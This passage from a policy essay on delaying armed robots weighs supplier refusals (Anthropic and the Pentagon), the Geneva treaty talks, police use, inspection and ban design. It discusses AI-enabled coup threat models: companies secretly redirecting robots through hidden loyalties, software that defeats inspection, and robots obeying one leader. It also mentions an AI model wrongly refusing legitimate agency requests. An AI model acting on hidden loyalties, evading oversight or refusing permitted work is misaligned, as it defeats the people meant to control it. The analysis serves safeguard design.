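As with export refusals, the delay depends on how soon the buyer can get a good enough substitute. Anthropic was unusually hard to replace. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports that in mid-February Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, and that a senior Pentagon official said removing it would be "an enormous pain". Even so, the department had signed seven other companies about two months after the break. Building a robot factory takes longer than installing a model, so a refusal by the only maker of a suitable robot might gain a year or more, but many companies make robot dogs.

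As an invented example, suppose each company able to make a suitable robot has an 80% chance of refusing to arm it, and the companies decide independently. The chance that all of them refuse is 64% with two companies but only 26% with six. Their decisions also affect one another, because a company may become less willing to refuse after seeing a rival punished or lose a large contract. If each company's chance of refusing drops to 50%, the chance that all of them refuse falls to 25% with two companies and less than 2% with six.

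A large buyer can do much more to punish a company than take its business elsewhere. The Pentagon official told Axios that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price". Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, while its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. The designation's lasting legal reach was narrower than Hegseth had announced. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that it covered customers' use of Claude only as a direct part of contracts with the department. But a small robot maker with one or two large customers might not survive the months a court would take to establish such a limit. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot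 Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Employees can push a company the other way. In 2018 Google helped the Pentagon use AI to analyse aerial surveillance images under Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, and Google did not seek to renew the contract. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir. Google also promised that year not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025. In December 2025 the Pentagon said it would deploy Google's Gemini models, Fortune (2026) reports. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but it does not seem to have delayed Maven for long.

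Staff pressure was less effective in 2026. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but both companies still signed agreements for classified work. A handful of people in the industry resigned, including one of OpenAI's leading robotics experts. Resignations might have more effect at robot makers, where a project can depend on a few people who know how to make a machine walk or aim. But from the start, a company like Foundation can recruit engineers who want to build weapons.

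A buyer can also accept a company's terms and then ignore them. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale would not physically prevent an agency from arming a Spot the way the Dallas police armed their bomb-disposal robot. Anthropic's contract had a similar weakness, since the company could not see what the department asked Claude to do. A supplier's strongest remaining power may be to withhold what the customer will need next. A deployed copy of Claude does not improve with time, so the customer needs Anthropic to supply a newer model. But withholding new models, like an embargo on spare parts, would work too slowly to stop a coup.

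Limits trained into the software are harder to ignore than a contract. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help solve the problem. A robot that refused to fire on a crowd could likewise hinder a plotter, unless he could replace its software. But the agency's requests were presumably legitimate, and a military robot that wrongly refused could get soldiers killed. The Pentagon also cited the risk of "hidden biases" in Claude as a reason to exclude it. Since the Pentagon won't accept two contractual limits, it is unlikely to accept a supplier's values inside its weapons, so Congress would probably have to require robots that follow the law.

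### Who should set the limits

Critics of company refusals argue that elected governments should decide how a country defends itself. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the appeals court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he says in an AFPI statement that a company whose software is part of military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

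This objection is serious because voters cannot remove a chief executive. An executive who refuses to help with mass surveillance might later refuse to help a government he dislikes defend an ally. Companies also have commercial motives, and a public refusal can be good advertising.

A company that refuses a sale has no veto, however, if the government can buy from someone else. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it could choose contractors who shared its views. He offered to help it switch to another supplier. Lin also held that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, but not to punish Anthropic so broadly. The charge of a veto is more serious if a company is the only supplier and withdraws during a war. Governments therefore have a reason to buy from several suppliers, which Forethought also recommends as protection against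 coups.

A promise to allow every lawful use also protects people only as well as the law does. If Davidson is right that current law might allow robots that simply obey the president, a supplier that had accepted "all lawful uses" could not object to them under its contract. Governments are the first to judge whether their own orders are legal, and courts may take months to correct their mistakes. For example, President Yoon was elected and claimed legal authority when he sent soldiers to the National Assembly.

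Keeping control of robots after selling them would be much harder to justify than refusing to supply them. A company that could disable its robots remotely might stop a coup, but it might also stop an army from defending the country. If it could secretly redirect them, it could stage a coup itself, using the kind of hidden loyalty that Forethought's researchers describe. A company can avoid this danger by stating its limits before the sale and keeping no hidden access afterwards. Congress could then protect companies that refuse particular uses without giving them control over the armed forces. It could leave the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere but forbid it to blacklist a supplier merely for refusing.

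## The Geneva talks and a delay shared between states

Sankaet Pathak argues that humanoids should be armed because China and Russia will not hold back. A treaty that also bound those countries would answer his argument, and governments have been discussing one for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Løvold (2026) describes it in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* as a framework with five protocols, each on one category of weapon. A protocol legally binds the states that join it, whereas partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime make no binding promises. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

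The protocol on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent. States agreed to it in 1995, before any army had used such a weapon in war, and 111 had joined by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). But it bans only using and transferring the lasers, so a state may still develop and store them. It was also easy to agree on, because few armies' plans depended on permanently blinding people. By contrast, software that chooses targets can go into almost any weapon, and several powerful armies are counting on it.

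### The November conference

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a single year of treaty negotiations. A Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees then suggested two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States replied on 4 November by proposing a non-binding document, which it argued states could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology changed. It also argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The table uses 日本時事新聞's comparison of the proposals with the final decision.

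| Proposal or decision | What experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | a draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peruvian chair | a draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | a non-binding document | first version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Conference decision | an instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates continued informally to get around its veto, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Russia says international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already governs autonomous weapons, the legal news service Jurist reports. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while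 the Americans were at least looking for a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition that Clearpath had joined in 2014, published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figure includes states that were only open to negotiating one, and some governments' support was weak. In October, France and Germany had been among 50 states calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). In Geneva, according to Stanciuc, France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a protocol. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

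*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. The supporters of a treaty gave up on a protocol and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft still included an instruction for experts to "negotiate" and a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the conference president also said that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

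States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. The decision leaves the instrument's legal nature open, and the experts are to recommend in 2028 whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts must also work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block that recommendation. Still, the decision goes beyond the 2023 mandate, which was only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The elements the experts agreed on in September 2026 include human command and limits on targets, duration and area, but no list of banned weapons.

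The laser protocol took almost three years to come into force after states adopted it. If the experts recommended a protocol in 2028 and states adopted it that November, ratification at the same speed would bring it into force in autumn 2031. The Chinese researchers who modelled robots clearing a building expected suitable equipment between 2030 and 2035. The Geneva process could therefore produce binding rules at about the time they were needed, but only if it avoided further setbacks, and Russia's conduct over the past week has shown how many are possible.

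### What China would ban

On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 for a resolution urging the convention's parties to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. But according to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian listed China among the states at the Geneva talks that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one.

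In April 2018, China said it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose to ban their development or production. Such a ban would restrict China little if it keeps to its published definition. Its position paper that month listed five basic features of these weapons: they are lethal, no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and they learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

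A 2022 Chinese working paper used the same five features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It called others acceptable, even highly autonomous ones, if people keep control of them and can suspend them at any time, and if they comply with humanitarian law. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a working stop button is enough to make it acceptable, and almost no general would want a weapon without one. The robot dog that Nexwise sells to Chinese cities would fall outside the ban anyway, because its net is not meant to kill.

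It is unclear whether China still held to this definition in November 2026. If it did, a protocol that China could sign would prevent very little of what China or the United States is building. The two governments might do better with a narrower agreement of their own. The United States said that presidents Xi and Trump had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week.

### Why a treaty might not reach the police

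Even a much stronger protocol might have made no difference in Seoul, because the convention applies only to armed conflict. It originally covered mainly wars between states. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars, for the parties that accept the amendment, but it excludes "riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence". Lawyers generally recognise a civil war only when organised forces fight each other at some length, which rules out soldiers dragging unarmed lawmakers out of a chamber or police firing on a crowd. A government could use robots to put down a protest in one night without breaking the protocol, which would apply only if the government's opponents organised and fought back.

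The definition that experts agreed on in September leaves a second gap. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, quotes it as covering a system that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator's intervention. This does not clearly cover a robot that chooses whom to gas, net or pin to the ground, and a ruler would use such force far more often than bullets. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), opened its definition with the bracketed words "Within the scope of the application of the CCW", so its drafters knew the convention's reach was limited.

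Governments often keep weapons for the police that they have given up in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on their own citizens. An 1899 declaration bans expanding bullets in war, yet many police forces carry them, partly because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit someone behind him. That is a sensible reason, but in both cases the treaty left police use to domestic law.

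The parties could close the gap with a protocol on autonomous weapons that also applies in peacetime, since the 2001 amendment allows later protocols to set their own scope. A ban on making or owning the weapons would also restrict the police indirectly, by cutting off their supply. Neither measure seems likely to come from the present talks, whose mandate concerns how humanitarian law applies to these weapons.

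### What human rights law requires

Human rights law applies to policing. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, prohibits arbitrary killing, and governments may not suspend this prohibition even in an emergency. The UN's non-binding Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) allow police to kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Under these principles, governments should also not punish officers who refuse an order to use force that breaks the principles. South Korea's Defence Ministry was still trying to write a similar protection for soldiers into law in 2026. Such protections are useful only while governments need people to carry out orders to use force.

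Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, warned in 2013 that states could use lethal autonomous robots to suppress opponents at home. He asked every state to stop testing, producing, acquiring and using them until there was an international framework. This was an early proposal for a delay that would leave time for safeguards, but no major military power adopted it. In 2014 he urged the UN Human Rights Council to take up autonomous weapons in law enforcement, since the talks in Geneva were about war.

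The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, went nearly as far in 2018. In General Comment 36, it said states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life and other international law. This position is wider than China's proposed ban because it covers the police and includes development. In November 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026).

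None of these statements is an enforceable ban. The committee's comments carry weight with courts but do not bind governments. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it, but declared that people cannot rely on it directly in American courts and does not let them complain to the committee. A government might also claim that its robots shoot only when strictly necessary, and that they follow this rule more reliably than frightened officers do. Under the committee's wording, the government must prove this first, which is a good rule for a state that submits to review. The wording also does not cover a robot that a loyal officer steers by remote control, because the officer decides whether to fire.

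### What inspectors could and could not check

The convention has no inspectors. If states appointed some, the inspectors could count robots, look for weapon mounts, and check how many control stations and trained operators an army had. They would struggle to establish whether a person or software chooses the targets, because a software update can change that without any visible sign.

Inspectors could cut the radio link during a test and watch whether the robot keeps attacking. If it stops, they learn only how the software installed that day behaves. Inspectors could also compare the robot's software with an approved copy by using a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But an army would have to let foreigners examine some of its most secret software, and the inspectors would have to trust the chip that reports the fingerprint. Even if the software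 matches the approved copy, it is hard to judge, because nobody can predict everything a trained neural network will do by examining it.

Inspecting a random sample of robots works much worse for software than for hardware. Suppose a state breaks the rules with 5% of a large robot force, and inspectors examine 60 robots at random. If the violation is a visible gun mount that they always recognise, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it is hidden software that they recognise one time in ten, the chance falls to 26%. It falls to zero if the army reloads approved software on every machine before the inspectors arrive.

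The agreed definition makes the job harder. As EJIL: Talk! explains, it depends on what a combination of weapons and components is capable of, and in a network one sensor may find the target, a distant computer may confirm it, and a third machine may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next. An inspector could examine each machine and find no autonomous weapon, even though the network as a whole was one. Read broadly, "capable" might also cover nearly every armed robot with a camera and a decent processor.

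A limit on hardware would be easier to check. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, whatever warheads they carried, so finding a single missile proved a violation. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years. States could similarly cap the number of armed ground robots, however they are steered, or require a control station for every few machines. It would be hard to hide thousands of large walking robots but easy to hide small drones, and police in Dallas showed that an unarmed robot can be armed within hours.

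Foreign inspection is also poorly suited to preventing a coup. Inspectors would check whether a human approves each attack, but the risk of a coup depends on whose orders the robots accept and how few people a plotter needs. No army will show a rival how its command system works. A country's own auditors could examine that system, and they have more reason to, because the robots might be used to remove their own legislature by force.

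### A treaty among willing states

Løvold concludes that states that want rules must now look outside the convention. States did this after the CCW failed to ban landmines in 1996. Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and they signed it 14 months later. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The General Assembly could also start talks by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the October vote suggests a majority would support this.

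The usual objection is that the most dangerous armies would stay out. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without Russia, China and North Korea would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. The landmine treaty supports this worry. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left it since Russia invaded Ukraine. States near a hostile power are unlikely to keep a ban on autonomous weapons that would help repel an invasion.

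The objection is much weaker for police robots and for armed ground robots kept at home. A Brazilian is safer if Brazil's police have no armed robots, whatever China's police have, and an army loses very little military strength under a purely domestic limit. Willing states could therefore write a treaty that covers only the use of force within their own borders. The treaty could apply in peacetime, cover gas and restraint as well as killing, include remote-controlled robots, and ban purchase as well as use. The states could also agree not to sell such robots to any other country's police. Negotiators in Geneva are not attempting any of this, and such a treaty would not need Russia's consent.

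Such a treaty would attract mainly governments that were unlikely to misuse robots. But governments change, and a treaty is harder to drop than a police department's policy. The landmine treaty requires six months' notice before a state can leave, and a state that is at war when the notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. A treaty on police robots could apply the same rule to states of emergency. A president could still break the treaty, but he would have to order the robots openly, while soldiers and police officers were still his only force.

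## Who can impose a delay, and whether one state's restraint lasts

Governments that signed a treaty on police robots would still need someone within the country who could make their forces comply. The table compares the main attempts at restraint so far, including some that never became law.

| Lever | Who imposes it | Who can undo it | Main exemptions | Does it cover use at home? | Delay so far |
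|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on killing by robot | city supervisors | the same supervisors | less-lethal force | yes, by city police | none that anyone has shown |
| New York police giving up Digidog | the department, under public pressure | the department or the mayor | other robots | yes, by city police | about two years |
| Local approval of police equipment in California | state law and local elected bodies | the same bodies | federal agencies | yes, by local police | about two months in Los Angeles |
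| Massachusetts H.5444 | legislature and governor | legislature and governor | armed forces, National Guard, defence companies | yes, by police and civilians | none, not law |
| Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department | the department or the president | remote-controlled weapons, urgent military need | no separate rule | the length of its reviews |
| Senate committee's rules | Congress | Congress | remote-controlled weapons | in part | none, not law |
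| Posse Comitatus Act | Congress | Congress, or the president through the Insurrection Act | National Guard under governors | yes, by soldiers | none, as it does not restrict purchases |
| American refusals to sell armed drones | the president | the president | a few allies | only through conditions of sale | little after 2011 |
| Robot makers' 2022 pledge | six companies | each company | purpose-built weapons, unarmed sales to police and armies | yes, for their own robots | unknown |
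| Axon's pause on Taser drones | the company | the company | other manufacturers | yes | up to four years |
| Anthropic's limits on Claude | the company | the company, or a buyer who changes supplier | other uses, other suppliers | yes, for mass surveillance | none visible |
| Geneva protocol | states, by consensus | each state for itself, by leaving | police work and riots | no | none, not agreed |

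The longest delays came after public anger, when New York's police gave up a robot dog and Axon shelved an armed drone. Neither delay affected soldiers. Neither organization lost much by holding back, since the police could manage without one robot and Axon had not yet put its drone on sale. A city council also answers to people who meet its police every day, and it doesn't have to plan for war.

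The forces that matter most for a coup are those near the capital that take orders from one person. In the United States these are the regular armed forces, the National Guard in Washington and federal agencies such as ICE. No measure with a known delay covers any of them. The president could restrain all three by signing an order, but the rule would have to bind the president himself. That leaves Congress, which funds these forces and can pass laws governing them.

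Besides its rules on human judgement, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would ban using AI or autonomous technology to "monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the US", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). On a broad reading, the military could not let an autonomous robot aim at a protester in Chicago. But a row of robots blocking a street targets nobody in particular, and a soldier who steers a robot by hand may not be using the technology the ban covers. The House version defers more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association.

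Political conflict may make Congress more willing to constrain the executive branch. Field sees both versions of the bill as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after firings of military leaders that some lawmakers consider politically motivated. Forethought expects a Congress controlled by the president's opponents to have more reason to oversee him. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, but they would still need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

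A country with a national police force can restrict both police and military robots with one statute. South Korea's National Assembly could pass such a law in a single vote, and a later majority could repeal it just as easily. American federalism produces many partial bans that no single vote can remove, but they don't cover the most dangerous forces, such as the military.

### When restraint pays without a matching promise

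A government that considers holding back alone has four things to weigh. Let *g* be the political safety a country gains by keeping robots out of domestic enforcement, *b* the policing benefits it gives up, and *m* the military advantage that robots would bring. Let *s* be the spillover, the share of that advantage that depends on also deploying robots at home. Restraint pays if

*g* > *b* + *s*·*m*.

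With the invented values *g* = 4, *b* = 1 and *m* = 10, restraint is worthwhile if *s* is 0.1, because 4 is more than 2, but not if *s* is 0.5, because 4 is less than 6. The break-even point is *s* = (*g* − *b*)/*m* = 0.3. If the military advantage doubled, restraint would still be worthwhile for any spillover below 0.15.

People disagree most about *g*. Davidson told AXRP he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, including coups by companies, at 10%, a number he called "very made up". If a 10% risk corresponds to *g* = 4, someone who puts the risk at 1% has a *g* of 0.4. For that person, the policing benefits alone outweigh the gain, so restraint is a mistake even with no spillover.

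The city and state bans suggest that *s* is close to zero for police robots and school drones today, since orders and experience from these uses add little to military strength. China's spillover is probably small for now too, but it would grow if Chinese police began buying robots by the hundred thousand.

For the armed forces, whether restraint lasts depends on what the law restricts. A ban on using military robots at home has a low *s*, since the army can still train with them and send them abroad. It also has a low *g*, because the robots could reach the capital within hours or days. A ban on owning armed ground robots protects the public much better, but the army loses their whole military value, so *s* is 1 for that kind of weapon. A state can accept that loss while the weapon is unreliable. With *m* = 2 for ground robots, restraint is still worthwhile, because 4 is more than 3. If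 better machines raised *m* to 5, it would no longer be worthwhile.

Export limits protect people in the buyer's country, who have no vote in the seller's, while the seller bears the costs. Those costs would be heavy for Turkey, whose leading drone maker depends on foreign customers to pay for its aircraft. Under a Geneva protocol limited to war, each state would also give up some military advantage without keeping robots away from its own citizens.

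Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a government can create spillover by its own choice. The company refused two uses of Claude, one of them mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon gave up all the others too, though no technical reason required it to. A defence department that insists on every lawful use makes its military strength depend on domestic uses it could have done without.

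### How the rival's choice matters

The formula treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but governments often arm because they expect others to. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), a classic article on why states that want peace still arm, compares two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. In the stag hunt, also called the assurance game, hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Each prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit caught alone, so he will leave only if he fears that someone else will.

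Small changes in the payoffs can turn one game into the other. The values in the table are all invented. Holding back is worth 3 to a government once the policing benefits it gives up are subtracted (*g* − *b*). Its score rises if it leads its rival and falls if it lags behind.

| Outcome for one government | Small spillover (lead worth 1, falling behind costs 1) | Assurance game (lead worth 2, falling behind costs 5) | Prisoner's dilemma (lead worth 5, falling behind costs 5) |
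|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the rival holds back | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Both deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this government holds back | 2 | −2 | −2 |

If the spillover is small, the government should hold back regardless of what its rival does. If it fears falling behind much more than it values getting ahead, it is in an assurance game and should hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, it should deploy whether or not its rival does, unless the two sides can make a deal that lasts.

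Domestic robots mostly fit the small-spillover case, where a government can act without a promise from any other state. Jervis's security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. He contrasts such steps with bars on a house's windows, which needn't alarm anyone except criminals. Keeping armed robots out of police stations may even make other states safer. Davidson thinks a country might become more aggressive abroad after an AI-enabled coup, so China has some reason to want American democracy to survive.

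A government may still behave as if it were in an arms race. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but omitted the possibility that neither would, and it recommended building. Sankaet Pathak's case for armed humanoids also omits mutual restraint, because he assumes that China and Russia will field them.

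Whether a state's restraint on battlefield robots lasts depends largely on what its rival wants. If China only fears American superiority, the two countries are in something like an assurance game, and better information could help both. If China wants to take Taiwan, a lead in robots would be very valuable to it, and the prisoner's dilemma is the better description. Misjudging a rival's aims is dangerous in both directions. Jervis argues that British leaders, partly because of how they understood the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances and helped to destroy Europe.

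Even in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation becomes possible if the two sides expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. He also thinks a state that could withstand being cheated has time to wait and see what its rival does. Some American officials opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb because they thought their country could safely come second for a while, but supporters expected coming second to be catastrophic. Armed ground robots, unlike attack drones, are a good candidate for a first step because neither side's army yet relies on them.

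There may also be less of a race than politicians suggest. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, told Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, and that AI takes up roughly 1% of the American defence budget. But he also thinks competition could push armies to hand control from people to machines. A race to adopt AI would also tempt governments to skip the safeguards.

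Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the temptation to skip precautions in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the chance of disaster depends on how many the winner took. Suppose that skipping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible ability to the highest, and that each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If no team knows its own ability or its rivals', the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams, the risk falls to zero if each considers a rival's victory only half as bad as a disaster, or if skipping precautions helps half as much.

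The model assumes an enormous prize for coming first, and no country wins such a prize by giving robots to its police. The model fits the battlefield better, though an army that comes second can often copy the winner. Its most useful lesson for robots is that a race is safer when safeguards do little to slow development. If engineers can develop locks and command limits alongside the machines, an army gains little by leaving them out.

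Armstrong and his colleagues also found that when two hostile teams in a race know how able they both are, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leading team takes more risks if its rival is close behind. Jervis thinks inspection helps when each side is willing to hold back as long as the other does. They can both be right if inspectors check only whether a country is keeping its promise and do not report how good its robots are.

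*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, however, argues that these two games are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Even Jervis, in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, objected that this approach takes preferences as given and neglects how they form. This gap is serious for robots deployed domestically, because the person who decides for the state may not want what its people want.

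### A leader who wants the robots

The safety *g* benefits the public, but to a leader who wants robotic enforcers it means a loss of power. He may therefore gain by breaking a rule that is plainly good for the country, even if he is not planning a coup. Forethought notes that loyal machines serve a head of state's immediate interests, whatever he intends to do later.

Whether he breaks the rule depends partly on his chance of getting away with it. Suppose he counts success as a gain of 1 and prison as a loss of 3. He will try if the chance that somebody stops him is below one in four. While human soldiers and police enforce the rule, that chance may be much higher. Every robot he acquires lowers it by replacing people who might stop him, so a ban has to stop him at the first purchases.

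The president may be able to do much of this openly. As Davidson notes, a president could argue that robots should obey him just as drones always have, and tension with China would give him a reason to hurry. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people already use a supposed AI arms race with China to justify abandoning long-established safety standards. The threat from China may also be real, but outsiders will find it hard to tell because the president controls much of the secret evidence.

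A head of state could also use emergency powers to get around a ban. Forethought warns that leaders could use these powers to deploy AI rapidly after a pandemic, a natural disaster or political unrest. In one of its scenarios, the leader launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure and lets a foreign power take the blame.

Congress has difficulty ending a national emergency once a president has declared it. In 2019 President Trump declared one at the Mexican border and diverted $3.6 billion from military construction projects to build a wall. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. The power he used to divert the money covers only construction, but Congress would face the same difficulty if it passed a ban on robots that a president could suspend in an emergency.

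In Seoul, martial law lasted until the National Assembly voted to lift it, so President Yoon had a reason to keep lawmakers out of the chamber. Emergency permission to use robots should instead end after, say, 24 hours unless the legislature approves it, so that a president who blocked the vote would lose the permission. He could ignore the deadline, but his officers would know that they were obeying an illegal order.

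Repealing a ban takes more effort than ignoring it, but a popular leader may have the votes. Forethought observes that laws are harder to pass and to remove than company policies, but Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors. The best time to pass a ban is therefore before anyone knows whom it will restrain. Forethought argues that even powerful people want to prevent coups as long as they don't know who will be in a position to stage one. Congress could pass a ban in 2027 that takes effect after the presidential inauguration in January 2029, since neither party would know in 2027 whose president it was restraining.

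Secret purchases could defeat a ban even while it remains in force. Forethought warns that a head of state or senior officer could misuse procurement to build a personal guard. The spending might be hard to notice, because a thousand Spot robots at about $100,000 each would cost $100 million, less than 0.01% of the Senate committee's defence spending bill. But the robots would also need technicians, chargers and a warehouse, so the purchase is more likely to be discovered through people than through budget figures.

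Forethought wants whistleblowers in national security agencies to be able to talk to Congress. It also wants the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to have more capacity to examine how those agencies use AI. Congress could help the auditors by requiring a register of the serial number and location of every armed robot, and letting leaders of both parties inspect it. The auditors could then visit a depot and count the robots there to check them against the register.

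None of this would stop a determined leader with loyal staff and several years to prepare. But Forethought thinks many potential usurpers are opportunists, who would seize power if they happened to have the means but would not go to great lengths to acquire them. A lack of available robots may be enough to stop them.

### Expiry dates, conditions and permanent bans

Legislators who impose a ban also have to decide how it ends. That decision determines which side has to act, and so which side benefits when Congress can't agree.

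| Design | When it ends | If Congress does nothing | What a leader who wants robots must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | on the date in the law | the ban ends | block its renewal |
| Conditional ban | when named safeguards pass their tests | the ban continues | get the safeguards finished, or obtain a false certificate |
| Permanent ban | when Congress repeals it | the ban continues | win a repeal |

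A fixed end date assures the armed forces that the delay is temporary and gives legislators a deadline for the safeguards. But it favours a leader who wants robots, because he can veto an extension, and he may not need to if legislators fail to pass one. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban ended in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. The date may also arrive before the safeguards are ready.

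A conditional ban ends when the safeguards are ready, so its length depends on how long they take. In the invented example at the start, a five-year delay was wasted in 60% of futures. In half of those, or 30% of all futures, the safeguards were on time anyway, and a conditional ban would impose no delay. In the 40% where the five-year delay helped, a conditional ban would last only as long as necessary. The difficult cases are the remaining 30%, in which safeguards arrive very late or never and the ban might continue for decades.

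Much depends on who decides that the condition has been met. A defense secretary under pressure might approve a weak lock, while opponents of robots might demand one that nobody could ever defeat. The law could avoid both problems by specifying the test. For example, it could give an outside team six months and full access to the software to try to make the robots fire inside the United States without the required approvals, or make too many of them obey one officer. The team would have to repeat the test after every major software update.

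Congress cannot reserve the right to reject a certificate by its own vote, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress may not overturn an executive decision without sending the measure to the president, who can veto it. Congress could instead provide that the ban ends only when it passes a second law accepting the test results, so the president would need its agreement to lift the ban.

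The condition for ending a ban must also specify what the robots should do when the authorities disagree about the law. Davidson points out that an automated army will behave in some way during such a dispute, whether or not anyone chose that behavior carefully. Strict obedience to existing law is not always best. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, noted that American independence was illegal, and Davidson conceded that a rule that looks sensible might prevent too much change. A ban that ended as soon as robots obeyed the law could therefore end too early.

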